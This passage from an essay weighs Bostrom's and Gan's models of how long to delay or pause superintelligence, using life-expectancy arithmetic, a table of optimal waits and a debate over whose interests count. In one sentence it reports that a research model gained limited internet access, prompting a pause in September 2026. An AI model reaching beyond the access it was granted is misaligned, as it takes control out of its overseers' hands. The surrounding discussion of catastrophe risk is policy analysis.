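Gan counts only the risk of catastrophe, but Bostrom also counts the people who die waiting for AI that might have saved them. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 if they permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

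If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, people alive today would on average live longer with a launch as long as the risk of it killing everyone, x, satisfied

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A halt is supposed to be temporary, so the more relevant question is how long to wait. The next table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for different levels of initial risk and rates of safety progress.

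| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits in this table are longest when the risk is high and progress is fairly slow. Fast progress means the work is soon done, and when progress is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extreme.

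Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers had built a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then study the system itself. In most versions of his model that include this effect, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years at that stage, before full deployment. In some, it is best to speed up development beforehand.

This conflicts with Gan's preference for an early pause, mainly because the two models differ on when a system is dangerous. In Bostrom's, the catastrophe happens at launch, so a finished but undeployed system does no harm while researchers study it, whereas in Gan's, a capable model is dangerous in every month that people use it. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, suggests that a system can cause trouble before its release. If so, building a system quickly and then waiting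 to deploy it is riskier than Bostrom's main model implies.

The model also seems to overstate the harm of a short delay. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average and a constant death rate, so 2.5% would die each year. The actual figure is roughly 0.75% of the world's population (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because deaths are concentrated among the old. With a more realistic death rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would be several years instead of eight months.

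How long it is best to delay superintelligence also depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now. Among them, the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, and giving extra weight to the worst off generally shortens the best delay. Valuing the near future more than the distant future usually lengthens it, unless life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Counting future generations could justify a far longer delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. In a reply to comments on the paper, Bostrom declined to endorse counting only living people as his view all things considered. One defense offered in the discussion was that this view is still broader than the one governments usually act on, since they give little weight even to living people in other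 countries.

Even on the narrower view, a halt that collapsed after a year might be worth having. If superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death that year, the delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, so a halt that did this would save lives overall. It would not save lives overall if it lowered the risk by only half a point, or if its collapse set off a more dangerous race.
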